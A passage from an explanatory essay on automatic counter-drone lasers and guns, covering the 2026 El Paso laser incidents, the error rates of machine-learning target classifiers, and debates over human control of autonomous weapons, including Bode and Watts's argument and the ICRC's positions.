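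22.6 m ÷ 0.3 m per km ≈ 75 km

A pilot would have to be looking toward the beam while it stayed on the cockpit, and both are unlikely, but the calculation shows why the beam's natural spread can't be the main protection for people. The White Sands trials also gathered data on aircrew eye safety, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Pentagon Task Force, FAA to Test Counter-Drone Laser*.

The main protection for aircraft is an automatic cutoff. Airliners broadcast their position by radio, and the laser shuts down if one of them is behind the target. During the test, it shut down when a plane on its way to Albuquerque passed within one degree of the line to a simulated drone, and the operators didn't know at first why. One degree is a generous margin, equal to 1.7 kilometers at a distance of 100 kilometers.

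The cutoff relies on aircraft broadcasting their positions, but some light aircraft don't, and military ones may turn the signal off. AeroVironment says that the wider command system also uses radar and can block a shot near protected aircraft. In a war, an enemy might switch the laser off by imitating an airliner's signal, which is unencrypted, so a navy would probably want a way to override the cutoff.

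Satellites need a different check because they follow predictable orbits but send no warning signal to those below. The US military's Laser Clearinghouse calculates when a powerful laser might hit a satellite and tells the laser's users when to keep it off. This works for a planned test, but a ship under surprise attack can't wait for a schedule, so either the weapon's own software must include the orbits or the commander must accept the risk of hitting a satellite.

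The 1995 protocol on blinding lasers bans neither these weapons nor laser jammers, but it requires governments to take "all feasible precautions" against permanently blinding people when they use lawful lasers. Blocked sectors, cutoffs and training are the obvious ways to meet that duty.

### A balloon near El Paso, and a drone at Fort Hancock

Late on 10 February 2026, the FAA announced a ten-day closure of the airspace around El Paso, Texas, but lifted it within hours. Earlier that week, a counter-drone laser had fired at an object that its users took for a Mexican cartel's drone but that was probably a party balloon.

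The Trump administration said that cartel drones had crossed the border and that the military had disabled them, but in most detailed accounts, US Customs and Border Protection (CBP), a civilian agency, was using the laser. The New York Times (2026) reported that CBP officials believed they were firing on a drone and that someone from the Defense Department was present. The weapon was an Army LOCUST at a site in New Mexico, according to Bloomberg Government's *El Paso Shutdown Puts Focus on Army's Struggle to Counter Drones* (2026). Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had approved lending it, according to the Daily Herald's *US military used a laser to shoot down a Border Protection drone*.

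An official told NPR, in a report carried by Michigan Public (2026), that the Pentagon had permitted CBP to shoot down the suspected drone. It isn't clear whether the permission was for this shot or for using the laser in general. Either way, people made the decision, and CBP's agents carried it out. No account suggests that the laser fired by itself or names the person who gave the order.

The Associated Press's *US military used laser to take down Border Protection drone, lawmakers say* (2026) reports that this first shot hit nothing. That conflicts with the accounts that the laser hit a balloon, unless the article means only that it hit no drone.

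The FAA closed the airspace because of the laser. Its top lawyer had warned the Pentagon on 6 February that using it without restricting flights created "a grave risk of fatalities or permanent injuries", according to *Inside the Debacle That Led to the Closure of El Paso's Airspace*, a New York Times article. A Pentagon nominee told senators that there had been 14 months of coordination and that the law didn't require the FAA's approval. Senator Tammy Duckworth (2026) replied that the same law requires the two agencies to assess the risk together first, in a letter asking three inspectors general to investigate.

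On 26 February, this time it was the military that shot down a drone, near Fort Hancock, about 50 miles away. The drone belonged to CBP, which hadn't told the military it was flying there. The Pentagon, the FAA and CBP said jointly that the drone had been "seemingly threatening" and inside military airspace, and that no airliners were nearby.

The automatic checks that AeroVironment describes would not have prevented either mistake. They protect aircraft that the system knows about and confirm that the laser has locked on to something, so they would not block a shot at a party balloon or an unannounced government drone. The operators misidentified both objects even though they had more time than any Phalanx crew facing a missile. A phone call beforehand would have been enough to prevent the mistake with the drone.

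At a closed briefing in March, officials from all the agencies admitted serious failures, according to a letter from Senator Maria Cantwell published by the Senate Commerce Committee (2026). On 10 April the FAA (2026) announced that its safety assessment had found no undue risk to passenger aircraft. The agreement lets the military use the lasers under conditions set in advance, with less need for emergency closures, according to *Integrating Counter-Drone Systems into the National Airspace* (Small Wars Journal, 2026). In June a congressman was still asking for a report on the El Paso closure (Lopez, 2026).

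The lasers went back into action on 25 August and, by the military's count, brought down 11 drones in ten days. The military says suspected drone flights in the Rio Grande Valley fell by about 75 percent, though Ryan (2026) notes in *Army Says Border Laser Cut Drone Activity 75%* that officials thought some operators might have changed their routes. Given what happened in February, it would be useful to know how soldiers confirmed what each target was before they fired.

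## Machine learning in the choice of targets

Laser operators on the Mexican border had to judge from a screen whether a small object was a hostile drone, and in February 2026 they apparently got it wrong twice. Software trained on radar or camera data can now do part of that job. Unlike fixed engagement rules, it can distinguish between objects that move alike, but its mistakes are harder to foresee.

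### Rules and scores

An engineer can test a fixed rule at its limits. Drozd responded only to objects moving at 70 to 700 meters per second, so an engineer could check the lower limit with two simulated radar echoes, at 69 and 71 meters per second, without testing every slower speed.

Such a rule fails when threats and harmless objects fly at the same speed. Simple limits on speed or echo size can't reliably separate small drones from birds, according to *Radar UAV/Bird Trajectory Feature Classification Based on TCN-Transformer* (Tong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026).

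A classifier gets its criteria from examples. Engineers collect radar tracks or images and label each one as a drone, bird, missile or aircraft. During training, an algorithm adjusts the classifier's many internal numbers until its output mostly matches the labels. For a new track or image, the trained classifier gives each label a score, typically between 0 and 1.

Someone also has to choose a threshold, the score at which the system treats an object as a threat. Raising it reduces false alarms but makes the system miss more threats. An airport guard who can check each alarm with a camera can work with a low threshold. A gun that fires by itself may shoot at friendly aircraft if the threshold is too low, or fail to protect the ship if it is too high.

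A detector's scores can also change abruptly for reasons unrelated to the target. *What Limits Thermal Infrared Drone Detection?* (Lenhard, Kels and Koch, 2026) describes a detector that lost a drone just as the camera's contrast shifted, although the drone was still visible. The detector has no readable rules that an engineer could have checked to find this weakness.

### Why most alarms can be false

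Suppose 1 track in 1,000 is a threat, and a classifier is right 99 percent of the time on both threats and harmless tracks. Out of 100,000 tracks, 100 are threats, and it flags 99 of them. It also flags 1 percent of the 99,900 harmless tracks, or 999. The share of its alarms that are real is

99 ÷ (99 + 999) ≈ 9%

Harmless tracks are so common that a classifier that mistakes even 1 percent of them for threats produces ten false alarms for every real threat. A second sensor or a rule based on how the object moves can remove many of these false alarms.

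| What has to agree before an alarm | Threats flagged, out of 100 | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| One classifier | 99 | 999 | 9% |
| The classifier and a motion rule that excludes 90% of harmless tracks | 99 | 100 | 50% |
| The classifier and an equally accurate, independent second sensor | 98 | 10 | 91% |
| The same, but the second sensor repeats half of the first one's false alarms | 98 | 500 | 16% |

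Independence here means that a mistake by one sensor does not make a mistake by the other more likely, which is hard to achieve. A large gliding gull may look like a drone to both the radar and the camera because its wings are still. Similarly, the motion rule is not independent of the classifier if the birds that fool the classifier are mostly the ones flying straight at the ship.

Microphones fail for different reasons than cameras do, so they might be a more independent check. In *Improving Acoustic Drone Detection Generalization Through Pretraining and Data Augmentation*, Reuter, Ohlenbusch and Rollwage (2026) set their detector's threshold so that it flagged 1 percent of one-second recordings without a drone. At that threshold, it detected about 92 percent of recordings with a drone, but only 78 to 83 percent, depending on its training, when the sites and microphones were unfamiliar.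 If the detector makes a separate decision every second, a 1 percent false alarm rate means 36 false alarms an hour. It worked at up to 150 meters, which a drone flying at 50 meters per second covers in 3 seconds, so it would be little help to a ship.

In *A Review of Automatic Classification of Drones Using Radar*, Ahmad, Rogers and colleagues (2023) report that a drone-detection radar tracked an average of about 6,500 to 11,200 objects an hour at six sites. At 8,000 objects an hour, a 1 percent error rate would produce 80 false alarms an hour. In 25 trials with real drones, their experimental classifier was 97 percent accurate and produced 3.4 false alarms an hour. At a base that one drone visits each day, that rate would still mean about 82 false alarms for each drone. A guard with a camera could check them all, but a gun that fired at every one would be unacceptable.

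Many tests don't reveal this problem because they contain about as many drones as birds. *EGD-YOLO* (2025) describes a competition whose color images showed about 36,000 drones and 30,000 birds. A program can score very well on such a test and still produce mostly false alarms outdoors.

### How well the classifiers work

Tong and colleagues used a military radar and checked what it had tracked with cameras. After training on 9,338 tracks, their classifier found 32 of 40 drones in a separate test and wrongly flagged 18 of 571 birds. So 64 percent of its alarms were real. If only 1 track in 1,000 were a drone, the same error rates would give

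80 ÷ (80 + 3,147) ≈ 2.5%

A simpler method in the same test, which combines the votes of many decision trees, found only half the drones but mistook two birds for drones. In the sparser sky, about 12 percent of its alarms would be real. Two errors are too few for a firm estimate, but the comparison suggests that the method with the best overall score may be the wrong choice for controlling a gun.

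The classifier also needed five radar measurements, which took about 10 seconds. A drone moving at 50 meters per second covers 500 meters in that time, and a subsonic missile covers 3 kilometers. This method might help a ship's crew with drones, but it is far too slow for missiles at close range.

Other researchers look for the echoes of moving parts, because rotor blades spin much faster than wings flap. Ahmad and colleagues put the rotor echoes 15 to 20 decibels below the echo from the drone's body, or roughly 30 to 100 times weaker, and roof fans can produce similar signals. *A Classification Recognition Method of UAVs and Birds* tested several methods on simulated echoes and found that all became less accurate as noise increased. When the noise was 100 times as strong as the echo from the rotors or wings, the best method was still right 80 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent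 for guessing.

Unfamiliar drones are another difficulty. Ahmad and colleagues warn that training data covers only some of the many designs a classifier may meet. Echoes can differ greatly between designs. In the simulations in *AirGuard* (2026), a large eight-rotor aircraft produced a layered pattern unlike those of the smaller drones with four and six rotors. An enemy might therefore get a new design past a classifier even without trying to deceive it.

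Detectors that use infrared images have similar trouble with new surroundings. Lenhard and colleagues tested several on three public collections of images, and all of them missed more than 40 percent of the drones in the largest collection. Their main detector missed 54 percent, but only 3 percent of its detections were false. When they trained it on other collections instead, as many as 76 percent were false. It also repeatedly mistook aircraft for drones, which would be the most dangerous error for an automatic gun.

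These figures are for single frames, so a detector that misses a drone in one frame may find it in the next. If the misses were independent, the main detector would miss a drone in five consecutive frames less than 5 percent of the time. But neighboring frames look nearly the same, so misses tend to occur in consecutive frames.

The detector missed 12 percent of drones over water, 22 percent against the sky and 68 percent in urban scenes. These results are more encouraging for ships at sea than for ships in harbor. When a drone's temperature was close to that of its surroundings, the miss rate rose from 38 to 65 percent.

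Fog and snow also make ordinary cameras less effective, according to preliminary tests in *SimD3* (2026). Researchers try to fill gaps in their training data with artificial images, including the rain, fog and snow scenes in *Beyond Clear Skies* (2026). *Training with synthetic data for drone detection in thermal imagery* (2026) reports that adding pictures of birds as counterexamples improved some detectors.

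### What armed forces are using

The clearest documented case of a gun that uses machine learning to recognize targets is Bullfrog, a robotic machine-gun mount made by the American company Allen Control Systems. In July 2026 the company announced that the Marine Corps had chosen it for a vehicle-mounted air defense system. *US Marine Corps turns to AI-powered Bullfrog as drone threats expand* (Sampson, 2026) reports that the US Army and Navy already use it.

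Bullfrog's software finds, identifies and tracks a target and aims the gun. The maker says an operator has to approve each shot, as in Phalanx's manual mode. TechSpot's *The Marines' new AI gun can track and target people* (2026) argues that this approval means little when software has done everything else. How much it means depends partly on how long the operator has to decide. A drone flying at 50 meters per second takes 16 seconds to cover the gun's effective range of 800 meters, which is long enough for the operator to look at a picture and refuse the shot. At 150 meters per second, a plausible speed for a jet-powered drone, the operator would have about 5 seconds.

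Ukraine is using learned recognition against such drones. In October 2026 an air force spokesman, Yurii Ihnat, said that automated turrets with machine vision had shot down jet-powered Russian drones, including the Geran-5. Defense Express' *Ukraine's Automated Turrets Using AI Have Shot Down russian Geran-5 Jet-Powered Drones* adds that Ihnat had at first doubted they could. NV's *How Ukrainian AI-guided robotic turrets down Russian jet drones with shrapnel clouds* (2026) reports that at least 12 turrets were in place across Kyiv, with eight more planned for the surrounding region. Neither report explains whether a person must approve each shot, so these interceptions don't establish that the turrets fire without human approval.

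| System | What the learned software does | Who releases fire | Status in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bullfrog | Finds, identifies and tracks targets | An operator, according to the maker | In use by the US Army and Navy; chosen by the Marines |
| Ukrainian turrets | Detect and track drones | Not stated | In combat around Kyiv |
| IRIS radar | Tells drones from birds | Nobody; it gives early warning | More than 500 deployed, according to the maker |
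| LIVET shotgun turret | Helps track drones | A remote operator | Demonstrated in Denmark |
| Raid Hunter 50 mm gun | Helps combine sensor data | Not stated | Unveiled in August |

Robin Radar's IRIS uses a neural network to recognize the echoes of rotor blades. *Beretta's New Counter-Drone System Packs Eight Benelli M4 Shotguns* (Newdick, 2026) and *AI-guided chain gun fires steerable bullets to shred drone swarms* (Szondy, 2026) describe the last two systems.

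The ordinary Phalanx's published criteria for identifying a target are fixed rules about motion, and firing automatically doesn't require machine learning. Some websites call the gun "AI-enhanced", but they are unreliable. Trophy is harder to classify because Rafael doesn't publish how the system's computer recognizes different munitions.

### Testing a weapon that changes

An update can change a classifier's behavior even when its purpose stays the same. Lenhard and colleagues trained a small and a large version of the same network on the same images. The large version reduced the share of false detections from 37 to 3 percent but raised the share of missed drones from 42 to 54 percent. If a navy installed the large version as an upgrade, the weapon would behave noticeably differently.

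New hardware can have the same effect. Another test used images of the same drone flights from two infrared cameras. A detector trained on the first camera's images worked almost as well on the second's as a detector trained for the second camera. When a detector trained on the second camera's images was tested on the first's, a standard accuracy score fell from 0.69 to 0.46. Replacing a camera therefore calls for new tests even if the software is unchanged.

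Testers also need results for each kind of object. Two versions could each make 100 mistakes on 10,000 tracks, the old one by flagging gulls and the new one by flagging rescue helicopters. Their overall accuracy would be identical. To be 95 percent confident that a classifier flags fewer than 1 helicopter approach in 1,000, testers would need about 3,000 approaches without a mistake:

0.999²⁹⁹⁵ ≈ 0.05

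No navy will fly 3,000 test approaches for each software update. Navies can replay recordings and use simulations, but 3,000 recordings of one helicopter on one clear day are not 3,000 independent tests. They also have to withhold some recordings from the developers, who might otherwise adjust the software until it passes on those particular recordings.

Tests that change conditions gradually come closest to testing a rule at its limits. *Evaluating the Robustness of Anti-UAV Detection under Controlled Fog Degradation* (2026) sets out a test at ten levels of fog, counting false detections as well as missed drones. A similar test of a weapon could establish the visibility below which its crew should switch off automatic fire.

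Additional Protocol I, the treaty that requires care for civilians in attacks, also requires its members to determine whether using a new weapon would be illegal in some or all circumstances. Lawyers can read the fixed rules that define a gun's targets, but they have to rely on test results to judge a classifier. Their approval should therefore name the software version, sensors and conditions tested, and specify which changes require a new review. Otherwise a government could approve a weapon that recognizes drones over open water and later use an updated version over a city without another review.

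### Fewer accidents or more targets

Better target recognition could have prevented some Phalanx accidents. The *Yugiri*'s gun could not distinguish a jet from the target it was towing, and the *Jarrett*'s gun fired at chaff. A classifier with a camera might have recognized the jet and blocked the shot. Ihnat similarly says that machine vision in Ukraine's turrets reduces the chance of human error.

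The argument is strongest if the classifier can only block shots that the fixed rules would allow. Its mistakes then can't cause the gun to fire at anything the fixed rules would have excluded, though they could block a shot at a real missile. But captains might use automatic mode more often as a result. If a classifier blocked 99 percent of wrong shots and a captain left the gun in automatic mode for 100 times as long, the total risk to friendly aircraft would be the same as before.

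The danger is greater when a classifier lets the machine fire at things that the fixed rules excluded. Human operators select small boats and slow drones as targets for Phalanx partly because its rules can't identify them. A navy with a good classifier could lower the minimum speed and let the machine select those targets, but the safety of everything else that moves slowly would then depend on the classifier's accuracy.

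Recognizing an object's type also doesn't establish whose side it is on. The object that the US military shot down near Fort Hancock was a drone, so even a perfect drone classifier would have flagged it.

On land, the wider range of targets can include people. TechSpot notes that the maker's footage shows Bullfrog switching from aerial to ground targets, with no visible software safeguard against selecting people. Drozd's minimum target speed excluded people, but a camera-guided gun has no such safeguard unless its makers add one.

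Engineers could, for example, add a mechanical stop that keeps the barrel at least 5 degrees above the horizon. At 800 meters, the gun's line of aim would be at least about 70 meters above the ground, higher than most rooftops. Engineers could test the stop at its limit, and no software update would change it. But it would keep the gun from shooting at low-flying drones.

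## How automatic firing came to be accepted, and the dispute over what it proves

Learned target recognition is new in these weapons, but since about 1980 navies have used guns that can fire without a person's approval. One reading of that record is that people can control a weapon without approving each shot. Another is that armed forces gradually got used to having less control without ever openly deciding to accept it.

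### Thirty years before the debate

Automation entered air defense in small steps. In the Second World War, American naval gunners tracked enemy aircraft by hand, although the Mark 14 gunsight corrected their aim for the distance a plane would travel before the shells arrived. Bode and Watts think that these gunners kept meaningful control, and that this control began to weaken when aircraft became supersonic and missiles improved. Three close-in systems then entered service within about two years: the French Crotale in 1978, the Soviet AK-630M in 1979 and Phalanx in 1980. Rival navies adopted automatic defenses at almost the same time, which suggests that the missile threat mattered more than any one navy's attitude to automation.

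In their history of these weapons, Bode and Watts mention no legal review and no public objection to automatic firing from those years. The history is brief and their study has a different purpose, so the omission is weak evidence that nobody objected. The Pentagon had required lawyers to review new weapons since 1974, and they may have approved Phalanx without anyone publishing the result.

Since 1987, according to Bode and Watts, US law has barred ballistic missile defenses from using lethal fire "except by affirmative human decision". Nobody has defined what such a decision involves. John Hawley, an expert on the Patriot missile system, found that the law made little difference and that a "warm body" at the console was enough to satisfy it. Lawmakers restricted automatic firing in missile defense in the same year as the attack on the *Stark*, after which critics asked why the ship's Phalanx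 had not been in automatic mode.

The wider debate began about three decades after Phalanx went to sea. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) first raised concerns about autonomous weapons publicly in 2011. The following year, the Human Rights Watch report *Losing Humanity* treated systems such as Phalanx and the Israeli missile defense Iron Dome as forerunners of fully autonomous weapons. It warned that people had only seconds to accept or override the computer's plan.

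By 2020, campaigners had become less worried about automatic defenses. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that includes Human Rights Watch, wrote in its answers to common questions about its proposed treaty that Phalanx and Iron Dome "seem to function within the bounds of meaningful human control" (quoted by Bode and Watts).

### "Automatic" and "autonomous"

Part of the dispute is whether these weapons are autonomous at all. Firlej and Taeihagh (2020), in *Regulating human control over autonomous systems*, describe a common usage in which an automatic machine gives a simple mechanical response, an automated one follows more complex rules, and an autonomous one can learn. Under this usage, Phalanx would be automated rather than autonomous.

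The roboticist Alan Winfield, whom Bode and Watts cite, distinguishes a machine that follows a fixed sequence of actions from an autonomous one, whose actions depend on its sensors. A robot vacuum cleaner is autonomous in this sense, though it isn't clever. Phalanx is arguably autonomous too, because its next action depends on what its radar detects.

Governments have used other tests for autonomy. British military doctrine of 2011 and 2017 reserved the word "autonomous" for a system that can understand "higher-level intent and direction", which no existing weapon can do. A House of Lords committee complained that this definition limited Britain's part in the international debate and recommended aligning it with other countries' definitions. In the Netherlands, where Thales builds Goalkeeper, two government advisory bodies proposed in 2015 calling a weapon autonomous only if nobody can stop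 its attack after launch.

The US Department of Defense defines autonomous weapons by what people do rather than how the machine works. Human Rights Watch notes that the Department's 2023 directive kept the 2012 definition of an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. The Red Cross uses nearly the same definition.

| Whose test | What makes a weapon autonomous | Phalanx in automatic mode |
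|---|---|---|
| UK Ministry of Defence | It understands a commander's intent | Not autonomous |
| Usage described by Firlej and Taeihagh | It can learn | Not autonomous |
| Winfield | Its actions depend on its sensors | Arguably autonomous |
| US Department of Defense and the ICRC | It selects and engages targets without further human intervention | Autonomous |
| Dutch advisory bodies | It does so, and nobody can stop the attack after launch | Not autonomous, if the operator can cut the burst short |

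The Dutch test puts weapons that otherwise look alike into different categories. SeaRAM would count as autonomous because its missile steers itself after launch, and so would a tank's interceptor.

People can choose terms for a weapon that serve their interests. According to Bode and Watts, people who call a weapon "automated" may do so because the word implies more human control. They also quote a complaint that arms companies emphasize autonomy in their marketing and play it down at the United Nations.

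The label "autonomous" would matter most under a treaty that banned every autonomous weapon, because the definition would determine whether Phalanx was banned. The Red Cross and the Campaign avoid that problem by defining autonomous weapons broadly and proposing different rules for different weapons, but they still have to explain why a ship's gun should be allowed.

### What the American directive permits

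A Department of Defense directive of November 2012 allowed human-supervised weapons to select and engage targets by themselves "for local defense to intercept attempted time-critical or saturation attacks". In a saturation attack, the enemy sends more weapons at once than the defender can handle. The weapons were allowed to defend staffed installations and crewed ships, vehicles and aircraft, but not to select humans as targets. These terms fit Phalanx and Trophy so closely that the drafters presumably had such weapons in mind.

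The directive calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" but doesn't require a person to approve every shot. Even senior officers have misunderstood this. In February 2021 Colonel Marc Pelini, who worked on defenses against drones, said that Pentagon policy required a person to authorize an engagement. *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, said he was "simply wrong".

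Paul Scharre led the group that drafted the 2012 version of the Defense Department's autonomous weapons policy. Scharre (2023), in *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy*, describes the 2023 revision as the first major update since then. The revision widened the list of defensive weapons that don't need review by senior officials. The list now covers "onboard and/or networked defense" of crewed platforms, according to DefenseScoop, so the weapon no longer has to be aboard the ship or vehicle it protects. It also covers supervised weapons that defend drones and robotic vehicles.

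The second change removes one of the original justifications, the need to protect a crew. A sailor on the *Stark* could have died in the time it took to approve a shot, but a few seconds' delay puts no crew at risk when the weapon is on a robot. The analyst Zachary Kallenborn, quoted in Breaking Defense, thinks the change makes it easier to develop an armed robot dog. The exemption applies only if the weapon targets equipment, so a robot that shot at people would still need the review.

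Officials know that such weapons can fail. The directive's list of possible causes, which Human Rights Watch reproduces, includes software errors, jamming, decoys and "unanticipated situations on the battlefield". The gun that fired at the *Missouri*'s chaff was a friendly weapon fooled by a decoy.

### Five reasons, and how well they hold up

In May 2021, the ICRC asked governments to ban autonomous weapons whose effects nobody can sufficiently predict and those that target people, and to limit the rest (ICRC, 2021). It named ship and tank defenses among the autonomous weapons already in use. In *ICRC calls for new legal rules on autonomous weapons*, Article 36, the British group that introduced the phrase "meaningful human control" in 2013, welcomed the ICRC's position as a significant development.

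The Pentagon, the ICRC and the Campaign accept automatic defenses on overlapping grounds.

| Reason | Pentagon, 2012 | ICRC, 2021 | Campaign, 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The target is a thing | Humans may not be selected as targets | Ban weapons that target people | They target munitions, not people |
| The area is small | Local defense only | Limit area, duration and scale | Relatively controlled surroundings |
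| Time is short | Time-critical or saturation attacks | Not a reason for permission | Not among its reasons |
| The rules are narrow | Testing before use | Effects must be predictable | Tight parameters |
| A person supervises | Required | Supervision and timely deactivation | A person can override |

The weapons are meant to target munitions, but their rules can also allow other targets. Phalanx tests an object's motion, and a jet with two people aboard can pass that test. Bode and Watts also found a Russian export catalogue that advertises the AK-630M-2, a newer version of the Soviet gun, for use against "open enemy manpower" on shore. An operator may aim those shots, but the gun is not limited to munitions.

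The American ban on selecting humans as targets doesn't settle how to treat crewed aircraft. A jet is equipment, so on a literal reading a gun may select it even though the shot will probably kill the pilot. The ICRC's account of current practice likewise lists aircraft and warships among the objects that autonomous weapons attack. The proposed ban would cover Phalanx in automatic mode if firing at a crewed jet counts as targeting people, but otherwise it would leave out some of the people these guns are most likely to kill.

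Vehicle systems do better on this point, because their targets really are rockets and missiles, but they are more likely to operate near civilians. The ICRC says that most autonomous weapons operate where civilians are absent, and that many stay in one place. A tank drives through towns, and an interception can hurt people nearby even when the system picks the right target. A later ICRC position paper, *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), proposes restricting these weapons to situations without civilians or civilian objects. Applied strictly, that would forbid a crew from leaving Trophy on in an inhabited street, where ambushes are most likely.

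Short warning is a good reason to automate firing, but it doesn't make firing safer or better controlled. The ICRC lists speed as a military advantage and warns in the same sentence about loss of control and escalation. The American clause also isn't limited to fast weapons. Twenty slow drones could count as a saturation attack, even though a crew might have half a minute to look at one of them.

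Narrow targeting rules best justify automatic firing on tanks, where a minimum target speed keeps the system from selecting people on the ground. The justification is weaker for tank systems that also engage slow drones, and at sea, where a friendly jet can meet the same criteria as a missile.

Supervision is the hardest of the five to defend. The 2026 paper groups vehicle systems with ship guns as human-supervised weapons that let the user "cancel or suspend an attack when necessary", but a tank crew can't do that when the system is responding to a grenade fired at close range.

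The argument that a human can supervise the system also conflicts with the argument that crews have too little time to fire manually. Having less time strengthens the case for automatic firing but weakens the claim that someone can stop a mistake, so a government can't rely fully on both arguments for the same shot.

In a written answer to Parliament in November 2014, Lord Astor said that a person assessed every target and authorized every release of weapons in British operations. He excepted a few defensive systems, such as Phalanx, that find their own targets, but added that a person still had to authorize them to fire. In automatic mode, that is true only if switching the gun to that mode counts as authorizing everything it later shoots at.

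### Bode and Watts's case that the standard has fallen

Ingvild Bode and Tom Watts, who study international relations, argue that such weapons have already changed how much human control governments consider enough. Their catalogue covers 28 air defense systems that at least sixty countries have operated. Eleven are close-in systems, including Phalanx, Goalkeeper and SeaRAM. Another eleven, such as Patriot and Iron Dome, defend a wider area, and six intercept ballistic missiles.

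The systems were chosen to cover all three types, the main countries developing autonomous weapons, and designs from the 1970s to the present. Two that campaigners considered unproblematic, Phalanx and Iron Dome, were added deliberately, as were three that had shot down airliners. Each entry describes the system's history, targets, upgrades and automatic functions. Where possible, it also gives the system's response time and the number of targets it can handle, as rough signs of how little a person can do.

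Many of the close-in systems, Goalkeeper among them, take about six seconds from detecting a target to engaging it in automatic mode. The Russian S-400, a long-range system, takes nine or ten seconds and can reportedly engage 36 targets at once. If an operator had to consider those 36 one after another within ten seconds, each would get

10 s ÷ 36 ≈ 0.28 s

which is barely longer than a simple reaction.

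Bode and Watts compiled the catalogue from company brochures, government fact sheets, news reports and other public sources, and they call its entries indicative, not definite. A company may exaggerate what its product does, and armed forces keep their instructions for using force secret. The catalogue can therefore show that a weapon has an automatic mode, but not how often crews use it.

To learn what operators do, they examined five disasters: the shooting down of Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988, Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 in 2014 and Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752 in 2020, and two cases of Patriot batteries hitting friendly jets in 2003. They conclude that automation turned operators from active controllers into monitors. Operators had less to do in normal conditions, but when something went wrong they had to understand a complicated machine within seconds. Operators also tended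 to trust the machine too much and lacked the training to question it.

The Iran Air case illustrates how automation can mislead people. The *Vincennes* carried Aegis, which gave the airliner one track number and then automatically changed it to match the number another American ship was using. The old number went to a US Navy jet landing on a carrier, and the captain didn't know about the change. His crew told him the airliner was descending, though the system showed it climbing, and the mix-up over numbers appears to explain the error. The captain of the frigate USS *Sides*, which had the same radar data but no Aegis, did not fire, because the aircraft wasn't behaving like an attacker.

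This is good evidence that a person can formally make the decision without understanding the situation. It is weaker evidence about automatic firing, since the captain of the *Vincennes* gave the order himself after about four minutes. Bode and Watts also chose cases in which the defense had failed. The study can't establish how much of the harm automation caused, because it lacks comparable cases in which operators stopped a wrong shot or crews with simpler equipment made the same mistakes.

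Bode and Watts conclude from the catalogue and the disasters that automatic defenses have shaped norms, or shared understandings of appropriate behavior. Governments bought these systems, used them for decades, upgraded them after accidents and rarely discussed what remained of the operator's role. In their view, this routine has made a minimal role seem normal. If a future treaty required "meaningful human control", governments could then interpret the phrase to mean what their air defense crews already do.

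Some of the evidence fits Bode and Watts's argument well. The Campaign called Phalanx acceptable partly because an operator can override it, but did not show that the operator has time to do so. In 2023 the United States extended its exemptions from defending people to defending robots as well, which is the kind of small step Bode and Watts describe.

Other evidence fits Bode and Watts's argument less well. Showing that a standard has fallen requires knowing where it stood before, and governments had no agreed standard in 1980. Colonel Pelini believed that the rules required human approval, so at least one officer's idea of normal practice was stricter than the written policy. Navies that had used automatic fire against missiles for two decades still put a person in charge when they began using Phalanx against small boats. They may have accepted only that a machine may fire by itself at missiles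 when nobody has time to choose, which is narrower than what Bode and Watts suggest.

Vehicle systems would have been a harder test of that narrower explanation, but Bode and Watts left them out to keep the study focused and recommended them for later research. The crew has no chance to veto a shot at close range, which supports the claim that control over the individual shot can disappear entirely. But these systems still engage mostly rockets and missiles, so they show acceptance spreading only to drones, which newer versions engage.

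### Control before the shot

Defenders of automatic firing can accept nearly everything Bode and Watts say about the operator and still argue that human control remains meaningful. People exercise that control earlier, when engineers write the engagement rules, testers check them, and a captain decides where and for how long to use automatic mode. By the same reasoning, a builder keeps control of a fuse even though it breaks the circuit automatically.

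Firlej and Taeihagh distinguish direct control, such as the power to override a machine, from indirect control through its design and testing. They quote an American delegation to the UN talks, which pointed out that an operator who presses a button by reflex has control over the weapon but exercises little judgment, whereas "judgment can be implemented through the use of automation". The case of the overloaded operator then becomes an argument against adding more human approval, since this won't make a weapon safer if the approval is often empty.

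Settings can also make a very large difference. Suppose that a friendly aircraft passes a gun's tests once in every 1,000 hours on average. If the captain uses automatic mode for ten minutes during an alarm, the chance of at least one wrong engagement is about

(1/6 h) ÷ 1,000 h ≈ 1 in 6,000

If the gun stays in automatic mode for a 720-hour month, the chance is

1 − e^(−720/1,000) ≈ 51%

The gun, its rules and its operator are the same in both cases. The captain's decision about how long to leave the gun on changes the risk by a factor of about 3,000, which is more than a supervisor with a few seconds to react could change it.

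The ICRC accepts part of this argument in its 2026 paper. It reasons that because an autonomous weapon fires without further intervention, people can make the legal assessment only before they activate it. In its view, each attack begins at activation, much as an existing treaty on mines applies several rules from the moment someone lays the mine. But it says the commander must make sure that every strike the weapon might carry out would be lawful, whatever triggers it, across the whole area and for as long as the weapon is active.

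A captain whose ship is alone on the open sea can come close to meeting that standard for a few minutes. It is much harder for a captain with friendly jets overhead or a tank crew driving through a city, because the people and objects that could trigger the weapon or be harmed by it keep changing. Control exercised before the weapon fires is therefore real, but its quality depends on how well the person who switches the weapon on can foresee what it will do.

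Bode and Watts object that limits set in advance can fail, and they give the most weight to the person at the console. They want international law to require that operators understand how the system selects targets, understand the situation around them and can question the machine's choice. These requirements are sensible for a Patriot crew with a minute to spare. Taken strictly, though, the last one would rule out automatic fire at a missile six seconds away and every vehicle system at close range, because nobody can question a choice in that time. Governments would have to give up these defenses or write an exception for them, for reasons much like the five already in use.

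The reply is strongest for weapons that follow fixed rules, because a learned classifier's mistakes are harder to foresee. The ICRC argues that if users can't understand, predict or explain what a weapon will do, using it amounts to firing blindly. The long use of Phalanx is therefore a fair precedent for controlling a weapon through its settings only when people can foresee the effects of those settings.

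At a conference in Geneva in November 2026, the 128 countries in the UN arms convention failed to agree on a mandate to negotiate a binding ban on autonomous weapons (Ziegler, 2026, *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*). Yet midway through the meeting, Stop Killer Robots had counted 98 governments in favor of binding rules (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). The conference let an expert group continue drafting until 2028 and left it to recommend whether the text should be binding (日本時事新聞, 2026, *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く*).
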